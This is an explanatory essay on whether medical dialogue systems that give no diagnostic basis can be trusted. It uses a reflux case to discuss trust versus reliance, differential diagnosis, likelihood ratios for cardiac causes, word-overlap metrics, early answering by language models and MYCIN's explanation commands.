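# Trust in medical dialogue systems that give no diagnostic basis

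## Medical dialogue systems and the claim that they are hard to trust

A medical dialogue system is software that discusses symptoms, diagnosis or treatment with a patient or a clinician in ordinary language. In one published exchange, a patient describes a week of slight, intermittent pain in the middle of the upper abdomen that sometimes spreads to the back. The night before, the patient's chest felt tight and their throat heavy, almost like acid reflux. A doctor asks about heartburn and burping. The patient reports a slight burning, less frequent since taking some medicine, and a night of broken sleep. The system then gives the next reply, a single sentence naming gastroesophageal reflux disease, in which stomach contents flow back into the gullet, as the suspected cause.

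The sentence reads well and may be right, since the doctor in the original consultation named the same disease. But the patient cannot tell from it which symptoms pointed to reflux, what else could explain them, or whether the tight chest, which can also be a sign of heart trouble, affected the answer. The exchange comes from *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis*, in which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2024) claim that people find such replies hard to accept. Other researchers commonly say the same. The claim is plausible, and it matters more now than in 2024 because far more people put medical questions to software.

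### Who uses these systems, and for what

Early research systems asked about symptoms and then named a disease. Most current ones generate replies with a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and can also discuss treatment or answer further questions. Hospitals and telehealth services run some systems for a single purpose. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that interviews a patient, proposes possible diagnoses and names a suitable specialist for each. It completed more than 55,000 dialogues in two months on a national telehealth platform.

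General-purpose chatbots receive many more health questions. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement from July, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. They ask it to explain a laboratory result, for example, or to help them prepare for an appointment or understand what a doctor said. OpenAI had put the number at 230 million in January, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* presents the difference as growth over the half-year. But OpenAI was still giving the 230 million figure in June, so it probably does not update the count often. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts only people who ask about healthcare, not about wellness in general. It reports one in four of more than 800 million regular users each week, and over 40 million people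 each day.

Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* states that the company's products receive over 50 million consumer health questions a day, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported in March.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many people are looking for a diagnosis than totals of this size do. The team took more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January 2026, left out business and school accounts, and had a language model sort summaries of the conversations by purpose. Requests for general information, such as how a drug works or what causes a disease, made up 40.7%. Questions about symptoms, health worries and test results made up 10.9%, and questions about conditions and their care made up 8.0%. The team regards the last two groups, "nearly one in five" conversations, as personal.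 They think the true share is higher, because a person who asks in general terms what causes a disease may be asking about themselves.

Within the symptom category, about a third of the conversations concerned new or unexpected symptoms, and a further 15% concerned recurring or long-term ones. Multiplying the shares suggests that roughly one health conversation in twenty resembles the exchange about reflux. If the same share held for Microsoft's 50 million daily questions, about 2.5 million a day would be of this kind. This estimate is rough because one conversation may hold several questions and the 50 million covers more products than Copilot. About one in seven of the symptom and condition conversations concerned someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent, so the person who reads the reply may not be the one with the symptoms.

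Clinicians also use such systems, mostly for purposes other than diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions with AI. The platform's monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period the clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries, of which 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Treatment accounted for 33.1%, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an account of the same study by the French-language organisation iamedicale. A question about treatment also depends on a diagnosis, but usually one the clinician has already made.

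According to the iamedicale account, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside their own field, where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. The account also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and that the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

OpenEvidence is one of several such products. Ophthalmology Times cites OpenAI as saying that millions of clinicians worldwide use ChatGPT every week for documentation, research and advice on care. The same article reports a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier, though this includes AI other than conversational systems. Companies are also building these systems further into hospital work. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*,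 from November 2026, announces improved clinical answers and agents that operate other healthcare software.

### The claim and its source

In January 2024, Xu and colleagues published a paper proposing their own medical dialogue system. In the introduction, they write that replies from systems built on pre-trained language models may look coherent but "usually lack an interpretation grounded in meticulous medical diagnosis". They then claim that clinicians or patients find it challenging to accept replies "without a clear and interpretable diagnostic basis". A diagnostic basis is, roughly, an account of how the advice follows from the facts about the patient.

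This second sentence cites only *Teaching and Learning Communication Skills in Medicine* (2017), by Kurtz, Draper and Silverman, which is a textbook on teaching communication to people who practise medicine, not a study of machines. Such a textbook could support the view that patients take advice better from a doctor who explains it. To reach the claim from there, one has to assume that patients respond to software as they do to a doctor, and that clinicians, who can often work out the reasons for themselves, need an explanation as much as patients do. The citation supports neither assumption, though both may be true.

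In the paper's experiments, three physicians rated replies for fluency, accuracy of medical knowledge and overall quality. Nobody asked them or any patient whether they would accept a reply, or compared the same advice with and without its reasons. The experiments therefore do not test whether omitting the diagnostic basis makes a system hard to trust.

The reflux case, which the paper uses to show the new system at its best, also complicates the argument. The human doctor's reply to that patient named the disease, suggested a drug and advised against greasy, fried and spicy food, but gave no reasons. The new system's reply is much the same. It gives a suspected disease, three drugs and some advice on diet. The system also produces a separate list of four possible diseases, with a chain of terms that links the digestive system and the stomach to reflux and its symptoms. The list shows that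 all four candidates were forms of reflux and none was a disease of the heart, but a patient who saw only the reply would not learn this.

### Three claims in one

The sentence about acceptance and the one before it contain three claims: that replies lack a diagnostic basis, that people do not accept such replies, and that people ought not to accept them. Xu and colleagues state the first two and imply the third by treating the lack of a basis as a fault to repair rather than a matter of preference. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

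To test whether replies lack a diagnostic basis, researchers would collect a fair sample from systems that people actually use and check each reply for the findings it relies on and the diseases it considers. One exchange shows that a reply without a basis can occur, but not how often. The claim that systems "usually" give no basis was a judgement about those of the early 2020s, and there are counterexamples. In a sample dialogue from Shaposhnikov and colleagues, a patient reports a headache at the back of the head, and the system offers two possible diagnoses, both tracing the pain to the neck, with a short reason for each. Researchers should also include doctors' replies, because if doctors in written consultations give no more reasons than the software does, the lack is real but not specific to machines.

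Usage figures are some evidence against any strong version of the claim that people cannot accept replies without a basis. According to iamedicale, 90% of OpenEvidence's users return from one month to the next, and people don't usually keep returning to a source they cannot accept. However, a doctor may put a question to the platform without accepting the answer, and may check the sources it cites or ignore the reply. Because the platform cites sources, its popularity is also weak evidence about whether people accept replies that offer no support at all.

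Ratings have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a test in which physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from OpenAI's models, 3,500 responses in all, and rated replies from the newest model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those the physicians wrote. So physicians can prefer a model's reply to another physician's, at least in a test that the model's developer designed. The test does not show whether giving reasons affected the ratings, because it did not compare replies that differed only in whether they gave reasons.

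To test the claim, researchers could write one piece of advice in two versions, identical except that only one states its diagnostic basis. They would randomly assign readers to a version, then record how the readers rate the advice and what they do with it. If the claim is right, readers of the version without the basis should accept the advice less often.

Whether people should accept such replies depends partly on how often the replies are right and how much harm the wrong ones can cause, not on how many people accept them. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health service. In 51.6% of the emergency cases, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use,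 in which people ask follow-up questions to give more context. Even taken at face value, the result is a reason to be careful with the chatbot's advice in an emergency whether or not the advice comes with reasons. Connecting it with the diagnostic basis would require knowing whether readers who see the reasons catch more of the errors. No experiment can settle whether a good record is enough to justify acceptance or whether patients are also entitled to reasons.

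The distinction matters in practice. If replies often lack a basis and many are wrong, but most people accept them anyway, the danger is that people accept too much. Designers who had read only the original claim would try to make people accept more. Alex Ruani, who researches health misinformation at University College London, had this danger in mind when commenting on the emergency study, and was most worried about "the false sense of security these systems create".

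### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Part of the difficulty is that "accept" can mean either believing advice or acting on it. Researchers measure the two separately, and four terms distinguish them.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire, for instance by asking people how confident they would be in the system's advice. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, measured by whether they follow it. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust. This depends on how the system performs, and researchers can check it without asking users, by comparing the system's advice with answers that experts have agreed on. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

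People can rely on a system they do not much trust. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about personal symptoms increase in the evening and at night, when ordinary healthcare is hardest to reach. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning may follow a chatbot's advice while doubting it, because there is nobody else to ask. Conversely, a person may believe the advice to see a doctor and never make the appointment.

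High trust can also go together with poor reliance. In an invented example, two groups of 100 patients consult the same system, and each patient receives one piece of advice. The advice is right for 70 patients in each group and wrong for 30. Group A gives the system an average trust score of 6.2 out of 7 on a questionnaire, and group B gives it 4.4.

| | Group A: followed | Group A: rejected | Group B: followed | Group B: rejected |
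|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice (70 patients) | 66 | 4 | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong advice (30 patients) | 27 | 3 | 8 | 22 |

Group A follows the advice in 93 of 100 cases. Its reliance is appropriate in 69 cases, the 66 in which patients followed correct advice and the 3 in which they rejected wrong advice. If everyone in the group had always followed the advice, the figure would have been 70, so the patients' own judgement lowered it by one case. Group B trusts the system less and follows it in only 68 cases, but its reliance is appropriate in 82, so a study that used only the questionnaire would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

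Having the right amount of trust overall is also not enough. Suppose a third group knows that the system is right 70% of the time and so follows 70% of its advice, chosen at random. Out of 100 answers, they would on average follow 49 of the 70 right ones and reject 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Their reliance would be appropriate in 58 cases, fewer than in either of the other groups, although they know how often the system is right. They have no way to tell which answers are wrong. A stated diagnostic basis might provide one if, for example, it let a patient see that the system had overlooked a symptom. It might equally make the wrong answers more convincing, in which case more patients would follow wrong advice and the trust score would also rise.

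The table also gives all mistakes equal weight, although medical mistakes differ in severity. A patient with a sore throat who rejects sound advice to rest at home may lose an afternoon in a waiting room. If even one of the eight people in group B who followed wrong advice stayed home during an emergency, the harm could outweigh that of all ten cases in which the group rejected good advice.

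## What a diagnostic basis consists of

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

Doctors often recognise a disease before they can list their reasons. *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009), which inspired the system of Xu and colleagues, describes two ways of thinking that together produce a diagnosis.

One way doctors reach a diagnosis is fast recognition. A medical student who sees a shingles rash for the first time cannot identify it, but after enough cases can do so without deliberate effort. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. The other way is slow and deliberate, which doctors use when they recognise no pattern. A headache that affects the whole head could come from muscle tension, migraine, meningitis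 or bleeding around the brain, among other causes, so the doctor has to look systematically for findings that tell these apart.

Either kind of thinking can overrule the other. A doctor who takes a rash for shingles at first sight may notice that it crosses the midline of the body, which is unusual for shingles, and start again. Conversely, a doctor who has learned a rule for estimating the chance of a blood clot in the lung may ignore it for a particular patient because of a feeling. Croskerry allows that ignoring the rule is occasionally wise but thinks it irrational as a general strategy.

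Recognition works worst on patients who do not fit the usual pattern. Croskerry cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack. Doctors made ten times as many diagnostic errors when these patients had no chest pain. The patient in the reflux dialogue mentioned a tight chest, but only after a week of pain in the upper abdomen, and it would be easy to attribute all the symptoms to the stomach.

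Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this two-part model is still dominant, but rejects the common inference that slower thinking would prevent most errors. Gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to missed diagnoses as biased thinking does. A doctor who does not know that heart disease can cause pain in the upper abdomen will not discover it by deliberating. But if the doctor writes down the reasons for a diagnosis, a colleague who does know can see what is missing.

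A diagnostic basis sets out reasons for a diagnosis that another person could check, however the doctor first thought of it. A doctor can therefore give one even after recognising the disease at a glance.

### The clinical note

Doctors have a standard way of writing up a consultation, the SOAP note, which has four headings. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, and "objective" covers measurements, examination and test results. The diagnosis goes under "assessment", and the treatment or further tests go under "plan". In Xu and colleagues' system, a language model sorts the dialogue under these headings. The system then searches for similar cases and diseases using everything except the plan, because the plan comes after the diagnosis.

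Written up in this way, the reflux consultation would have a full subjective section. The objective section would be visibly empty, since nobody examined the patient, took their pulse or blood pressure, or recorded an ECG. But a doctor can complete all four sections without giving any reasons that connect them, because one word is enough for the assessment.

### The four parts

A diagnostic basis consists of the findings used, the diseases considered, how the findings were weighed, and how the advice follows from them.

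The findings include symptoms the patient does not have. When the doctor asked about acid reflux, the patient reported none worth noticing, which counts slightly against the diagnosis. It also helps to know what nobody asked, because the dialogue leaves out the patient's age and whether the pain comes on with exertion, and both matter if the heart is a possible cause.

The diseases considered make up the differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, ordered by likelihood or danger. The list should include dangerous diseases that the doctor considered and rejected, because a reader who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell whether the doctor considered them.

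Weighing means stating which disease each finding favours and how strongly. This can be done without numbers, as in "Tightness in the chest is common in both reflux and heart disease, so it does little to distinguish them."

The last part explains how the diagnosis, and any remaining doubt about it, led to the advice. Two doctors may agree that reflux is the most likely explanation and still disagree about whether the patient needs a heart test before trying a reflux drug. They disagree about how much risk to accept, which the diagnosis alone does not show.

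All four parts can fit in three sentences, as in this invented reply to the reflux patient: "The burning and the pain in your upper abdomen suggest reflux. A tight chest can come from reflux too, but it can also come from the heart, and nothing you have told me rules that out. Please have your heart checked today before you treat this as reflux." Such a reply may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what actually determined the advice.

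### The diagnosis as an argument

The four parts resemble an older scheme for arguments in general. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin replaced the traditional "premise" and "conclusion" with six terms. Zhan, Tan and colleagues match each term to a step in clinical reasoning and train language models to write diagnoses in this form (*From Answers to Arguments*, 2026). The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the reflux patient.

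| Toulmin's term | In a diagnosis | For the reflux patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The diagnosis | The patient has reflux disease |
| Data | Symptoms, signs and test results | Upper abdominal pain and slight burning, with less burning since taking a medicine |
| Warrant | Why these findings support this disease | Stomach contents irritate the gullet, which causes burning |
| Backing | The medical knowledge behind the warrant | Guidelines that treat heartburn as a typical symptom of reflux |
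| Qualifier | How certain the diagnosis is | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Other diseases that could explain the findings | Unless the pain comes from the heart, the pancreas or the gallbladder |

The warrant is the hardest part to get right. *Toulmin's Warrants* argues that people who adopt the scheme often distort the concept. For Toulmin, a warrant is a general rule that a certain kind of data entitles a person to draw a certain kind of conclusion. Zhan and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the bodily mechanism that links disease and finding. A real mechanism can still give a diagnosis very little support. Reflux can cause a tight chest, for example, but so can heart disease. A doctor is entitled to prefer reflux only if the findings are more common in patients with reflux than in patients with the alternatives.

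In Toulmin's scheme, a rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant fails. An important one for reflux is chest pain that comes from the heart. The *Vietnam Association of Gastroenterology (VNAGE) guideline* lists heartburn and regurgitation as typical symptoms of reflux and notes that an expert consensus has added a third, non-cardiac chest pain. So chest pain supports a diagnosis of reflux only after someone has excluded the heart as its source, and no one has yet done that for this patient's tight chest.

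The argument in the table also stops at the diagnosis. The advice needs a second argument, with the diagnosis and its uncertainty as the data. Guideline Central's *Diagnosis and Management of Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease* (2021) recommends that patients with heartburn and regurgitation, but no alarming symptoms, try a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that suppresses stomach acid, for eight weeks. For patients with chest pain, it instead recommends tests for reflux once an adequate evaluation has excluded heart disease. The system that Xu and colleagues built recommended rabeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor, which would suit a patient in the first group. This patient had slight burning, no noticeable regurgitation and a tight chest, and arguably belonged in the second.

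### What can pass for a basis

A reply can offer several kinds of support without giving its diagnostic basis.

If the sentence "I suspect reflux disease" ended with a link to the guideline, the citation would supply backing in Toulmin's sense. A reader could use it to confirm that doctors treat heartburn and regurgitation with acid-suppressing drugs, but not that this patient has those symptoms or that anyone had considered a heart problem. The diagnosis could therefore be wrong even if the citation were accurate and relevant to the disease.

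A confidence score does not show which symptoms led to a diagnosis. The system of Xu and colleagues gives each disease a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those above 0.8, a cut-off the team chose because it gave the best match with the recorded diagnoses in a set of test dialogues. Since the system scores each disease separately, the scores need not add up to 1, and several diseases can pass at once. If a reply read "reflux disease, 0.85", the other explanations would not necessarily share the remaining 0.15. If 85% of the answers marked 0.85 were right, the score would help people decide how far to rely on the system in general, but it still would not show this patient whether the tight chest had affected the diagnosis.

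Explaining a disease in plain language is useful to a patient who has it, but it gives no reason to think the patient has it. *Heartburn's Hidden Impact* quotes the American College of Gastroenterology's definition of reflux disease. A system could put that definition into simple words, and it would still be true if the patient were having a heart attack. One of the older systems in the comparison by Xu and colleagues made a similar mistake when it told the reflux patient that the trouble seemed to come from too much stomach acid. It named a cause for the symptoms without giving any reason to believe it.

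The last candidate is an account of the network's internals. The chain of terms that Xu and colleagues present for the reflux case ends in upper abdominal pain, burning behind the breastbone and acid reflux. They selected terms with high attention weights, which set how much each term contributes to the network's calculation. But although the patient had compared one sensation to acid reflux, they told the doctor when asked that they had not noticed any. The chain may therefore describe the calculation correctly and still be wrong as a list of this patient's findings. A high weight also doesn't show whether a symptom counted for or against the diagnosis.

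### What the list of diseases exposes

The system's bare answer to the reflux patient could come from a careful doctor who had considered a heart problem and ruled it out, or from a system that had never checked for one.

The differential diagnosis separates the two cases. Its four entries are gastroesophageal reflux, reflux esophagitis (inflammation of the gullet caused by reflux), bile reflux gastritis (irritation of the stomach by bile) and duodenogastric reflux (backflow from the small intestine into the stomach). Xu and colleagues comment that physicians still need to confirm or rule out the other diseases on the list, but the list contains no heart conditions for them to check.

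Other organs are missing too. *Extra-Esophageal Presentation of Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease* (2020) lists heart attack, a tear in the wall of the aorta and a blood clot in the lung among the life-threatening causes of chest pain. It also names inflammation of the pancreas and of the gallbladder as causes outside the heart. Pancreatic pain often spreads to the back, as this patient's did.

A clinician would probably notice these omissions at once. A patient might not, though some would know what to ask. *Heartburn or angina?* (Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues, 2009) reports on 1,212 people aged 35 or over who saw a general practitioner in Germany with chest pain. About half of those whose pain turned out to come from reflux had thought it came from the heart. A patient with that worry could look for the heart on the list and ask why it was not there.

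The list alone would not show whether the system considered heart disease. The system starts with the 50 diseases that best match the patient and discards those that score 0.8 or less, so heart disease may have scored too low or may never have been among the 50. The case appears to come from a collection of consultations centred on twelve digestive diseases, which would make it more likely that heart disease was never a candidate. A reader would need to see the rejected diseases and the reasons for rejecting them to know which happened.

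### Weighing a finding with numbers

How much should a tight chest raise the suspicion of heart disease? Probability theory gives an exact rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that they do not. Prior odds are the odds before taking the finding into account, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it. A finding with a ratio above 1 raises the odds of the disease, one with a ratio below 1 lowers them, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

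An illustrative prior of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 0.105, which is a probability of about 9.5% (0.105 divided by 1.105).

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have a cardiac cause and 950 do not. If the finding occurs in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, 30 patients with a cardiac cause and 285 without one have it. So 30 of the 315 patients with the finding, or about 9.5%, have a cardiac cause.

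Published ratios for this patient's symptoms are mostly smaller. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) combined 24 studies with almost 73,000 patients. Tight or oppressive chest pain occurred in 68% of those with acute coronary syndrome and 54% of those without, and the pooled ratio was 1.28. The ratio is this low because other diseases feel similar. Among the 42 reflux patients in the study by Bösner and colleagues, slightly more described their pain as pressing (36%) than as burning (31%).

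For pain that spreads to the back, Raat and colleagues found a ratio of 1.18, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 1.85, so the symptom may make acute coronary syndrome more or less likely. *Focused Chest Pain Assessment for Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a much higher ratio of 3.36, based on 47 of 82 patients with the syndrome having pain that spread to the back, compared with 14 of 82 patients without the syndrome. The table shows how much the choice of ratio and prior matters.

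| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 5% prior | Probability from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain spreading to the back, 24-study analysis | 1.18 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Tight or oppressive chest pain, 24-study analysis | 1.28 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Illustrative finding | 2 | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Pain spreading to the back, study of 164 patients | 3.36 | 15.0% | 27.2% |

The patient had several of these symptoms at once. Raat and colleagues also give a ratio of 1.38 for upper abdominal pain, again with wide uncertainty. Multiplying it by the ratios for tightness and for pain spreading to the back gives about 2.1, close to the illustrative value. This is valid only if the symptoms are independent within each group of patients, and they probably are not, because all three may describe a single pain. For heart attacks alone, the ratios for the same three symptoms multiply to about 0.6,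 which would lower the probability. On this evidence, the symptoms do not change the estimate much in either direction, and it depends mostly on the prior.

The prior varies with the setting. In the German study, 180 of the 1,212 patients had coronary heart disease, more than four times as many as had reflux disease. Most of the coronary cases were stable, and a little under 4% of all the patients appear to have had an acute form. In two studies of calls to out-of-hours services, both included in the analysis by Raat and colleagues, the share with acute coronary syndrome was 9% and 11%. By contrast, *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* cites figures in which digestive problems are the most common cause of chest pain, at 42%, ahead of heart disease at 31%.

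None of these groups matches a patient who complained mainly of abdominal pain and never gave an age. Age alone could change the prior substantially, since the coronary patients in the German study averaged 69 years old and the reflux patients 58. The 5% figure is therefore reasonable only as an illustration.

### From the probability to the advice

At 9.5%, the patient most likely has no acute heart problem, so a system that reports only the most probable disease would answer "reflux" both before and after the calculation. But the advice should change, because about one in ten such patients would have a condition that can kill within hours. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* recommends using symptoms as part of a strategy that includes an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.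 The patient should have these tests before trying the reflux drugs.

If the system's scores were true probabilities, the cut-off of 0.8 would keep a disease with a probability of 9.5% off the list, however dangerous it was. A list meant to guide advice needs a lower threshold for diseases that are dangerous to miss.

Likelihood ratios can also help a doctor choose the next question. The doctor in the dialogue asked about acid reflux, heartburn and burping. Bösner and colleagues found that pain that gets worse with eating had a likelihood ratio of 10.5 for reflux disease, which raises the probability of the disease from their starting figure of 3.5% to about 28%. The true ratio may be lower, because the panel that settled the diagnoses relied largely on patients' accounts of their symptoms. Still, asking about meals would probably have been more informative than asking about burping.

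A physical examination could lower the estimated chance of an acute heart problem. According to Raat and colleagues, tenderness when a doctor presses on the chest wall has a likelihood ratio of 0.24 for acute coronary syndrome, which would lower the estimate from 9.5% to about 2.5%. A dialogue system cannot perform this test, and a patient who tries it at home is not repeating the test that the studies evaluated. Even with a reliable result, someone would have to decide whether a 2.5% chance is low enough to leave the patient at home.

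## How systems produce a reply, with and without a diagnosis first

A system can produce a sentence such as "I suspect reflux disease" without any of these calculations. The bare reply to the reflux patient came from BART, a language model that Xu and colleagues trained on recorded consultations as a baseline for their own system. BART learned to continue a conversation in the words a doctor would use, but its training did not check whether it also made a diagnosis along the way.

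### Learning to continue a doctor's words

In an end-to-end design, one network turns the conversation into a reply, with no separate step for the diagnosis. The training data comes from medical consultation websites. One dataset, MedDG, has about 17,000 dialogues, mostly about twelve digestive diseases. Another, KaMed, has more than 63,000 dialogues from nearly 100 hospital departments.

For each of the doctor's turns, the network receives the conversation so far and gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

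loss = −Σ log p(wᵢ | conversation so far, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th word of the doctor's actual reply. With natural logarithms, a word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the network gave it a probability of 0.05.

If the doctor wrote "I suspect reflux", the network can lower its loss by giving "reflux" a higher probability after "I suspect". It can learn to do this from any regularity in the data. Patients who mention burning may often receive this diagnosis, or reflux may simply be common in the collection. The formula has no term for the diseases considered, the weight of each finding, or whether the diagnosis is correct. If the doctor was wrong, the loss is still lowest when the network repeats the mistake.

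A network trained this way may still compute something like a diagnosis internally, since identifying the disease helps to predict the doctor's words. But the training doesn't require the network to do this or to mention a diagnosis in its reply. The doctor in the reflux case gave no reasons, and a network that imitates such replies well will leave them out too.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reasoning Like a Doctor*, a follow-up to their first system, that these models rely too heavily on which symptoms and diseases occur together in the training data. As a result, the models tend to ask about the most frequent symptoms and name the most common disease. This is a premise of the paper, not a result, but it fits the training objective. Among patients with upper abdominal pain and burning, the tendency would be hard to notice because the most common diagnosis is usually right, but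 it would harm the few whose pain comes from the heart.

### Why word-overlap scores favour imitation

Developers usually test such a model by counting the words its replies share with the doctor's. In *BP4ER*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier systems for producing fluent replies without explaining the process behind them, but they also use BLEU and ROUGE, the two standard scores of this kind. Roughly, BLEU measures how much of the system's reply appears in the doctor's, and ROUGE measures how much of the doctor's reply appears in the system's.

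In an invented example, the doctor wrote "You probably have reflux disease."

| System's reply | Its words that the doctor also used | The doctor's words that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| You probably have heart disease. | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The burning suggests reflux. | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| You probably have reflux disease. The burning after meals suggests it. | 5 of 11 | 5 of 5 |

The reply with the wrong diagnosis scores much higher than the one that gives the correct diagnosis and the reason for it. Adding a reason to an exact copy of the doctor's sentence cuts the first score by more than half. The real scores also count sequences of words, but this would not change the ranking here.

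The three physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiments rated replies in 100 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings alongside scores on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. DFMed is an earlier system that predicts which medical terms the doctor will use and the purpose of the doctor's next turn, such as asking about symptoms.

| System | ROUGE-2 | Fluency | Knowledge accuracy | Overall quality |
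|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 14.40 | 3.77 | 1.87 | 3.12 |
| BART with medical terms added to its input | 13.67 | 3.79 | 2.05 | 3.41 |
| DFMed | 14.21 | 3.91 | 2.26 | 3.59 |
| Xu and colleagues' system | 14.37 | 4.08 | 2.41 | 3.83 |

BART had the highest ROUGE-2 score of the eleven systems compared, by a tiny margin, but the physicians gave it the lowest rating for knowledge. BLEU matches the physicians' ratings better, since it puts Xu and colleagues' system well ahead of BART. The physicians thought BART's replies read fairly well but contained poor medicine, a combination that a patient would find hard to detect. The best system in the table has nearly the same gap between fluency and knowledge. The physicians agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences in the table mean little.

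### Larger models and early answers

Today's large language models also start by learning to predict the next word, but from far more text than a collection of consultations. Developers then train them further on examples of good answers and feedback about the models' own answers. Such a model can usually write a differential diagnosis when asked, so whether a reply includes its diagnostic basis now depends much more on the developer's or user's instructions.

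Word overlap is an especially poor guide to these models because nobody trained them to sound like the doctors in the collection. *Reasoning Like a Doctor* reports a ROUGE-1 score of 13.99 for GPT-4 on the digestive dialogues, less than half of BART's 29.03. GPT-4 scores higher than BART on BLEU-1, 42.19 against 34.94, but neither metric measures the quality of the medical advice.

Large models have a different weakness in consultations. They may answer before they have asked enough questions. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a patient's opening complaint and a short list of possible diseases. At each step, the model could name a disease or ask about one more symptom. A second copy of GPT-4 played the patient and answered only yes or no.

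GPT-4 Turbo asked an average of 0.4 questions per case on one set of 142 consultations and 0.6 on another set of 104. Telling it to reason step by step made it ask even fewer. When it was allowed to ask questions, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 57.7% on the first set, a difference of about two patients, and rose from 62.5% to 65.4% on the second, a difference of about three. These changes are too small to show whether its questions helped or harmed accuracy. Claude 3 Opus asked 1.8 questions per case, and its accuracy on the second set rose from 62.5% to 73.1%, a difference of about eleven patients.

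The set-up may have encouraged the model to rush, since it had only four or five diseases to choose from. The models tested also date from early 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models of late 2026 answer too soon. Asking more questions helps only if the answers separate one disease from another. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) tested a somewhat newer small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on simulated patients who described their symptoms vaguely. Its conversations lasted 7.5 turns on average, but its first choice of disease matched only 14% of the recorded diagnoses.

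An early answer also limits what any explanation can contain. If the system never asks the reflux patient whether exertion brings on the pain, even a complete and accurate account of its reasons will lack a finding that could have changed the advice.

### MYCIN and the WHY command

Programs that reach a conclusion by explicit steps are much older than those that imitate doctors' replies. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections using if-then rules that its developers collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes one of these rules, about bacteria seen under a microscope. If the organism is round and gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard purple stain, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty of 0.8 on MYCIN's own scale.

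MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, either from further rules or by asking the physician. It recorded every goal and every rule it tried, including the condition on which a rule failed.

The physician could inspect this record during the consultation. In one published session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has already established and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level in its reasoning and explains that it needs the category to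 identify the organism.

The HOW command traces MYCIN's findings back to their basis. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites the rule behind this conclusion and the certainty attached. When the physician asks where the stain result came from, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

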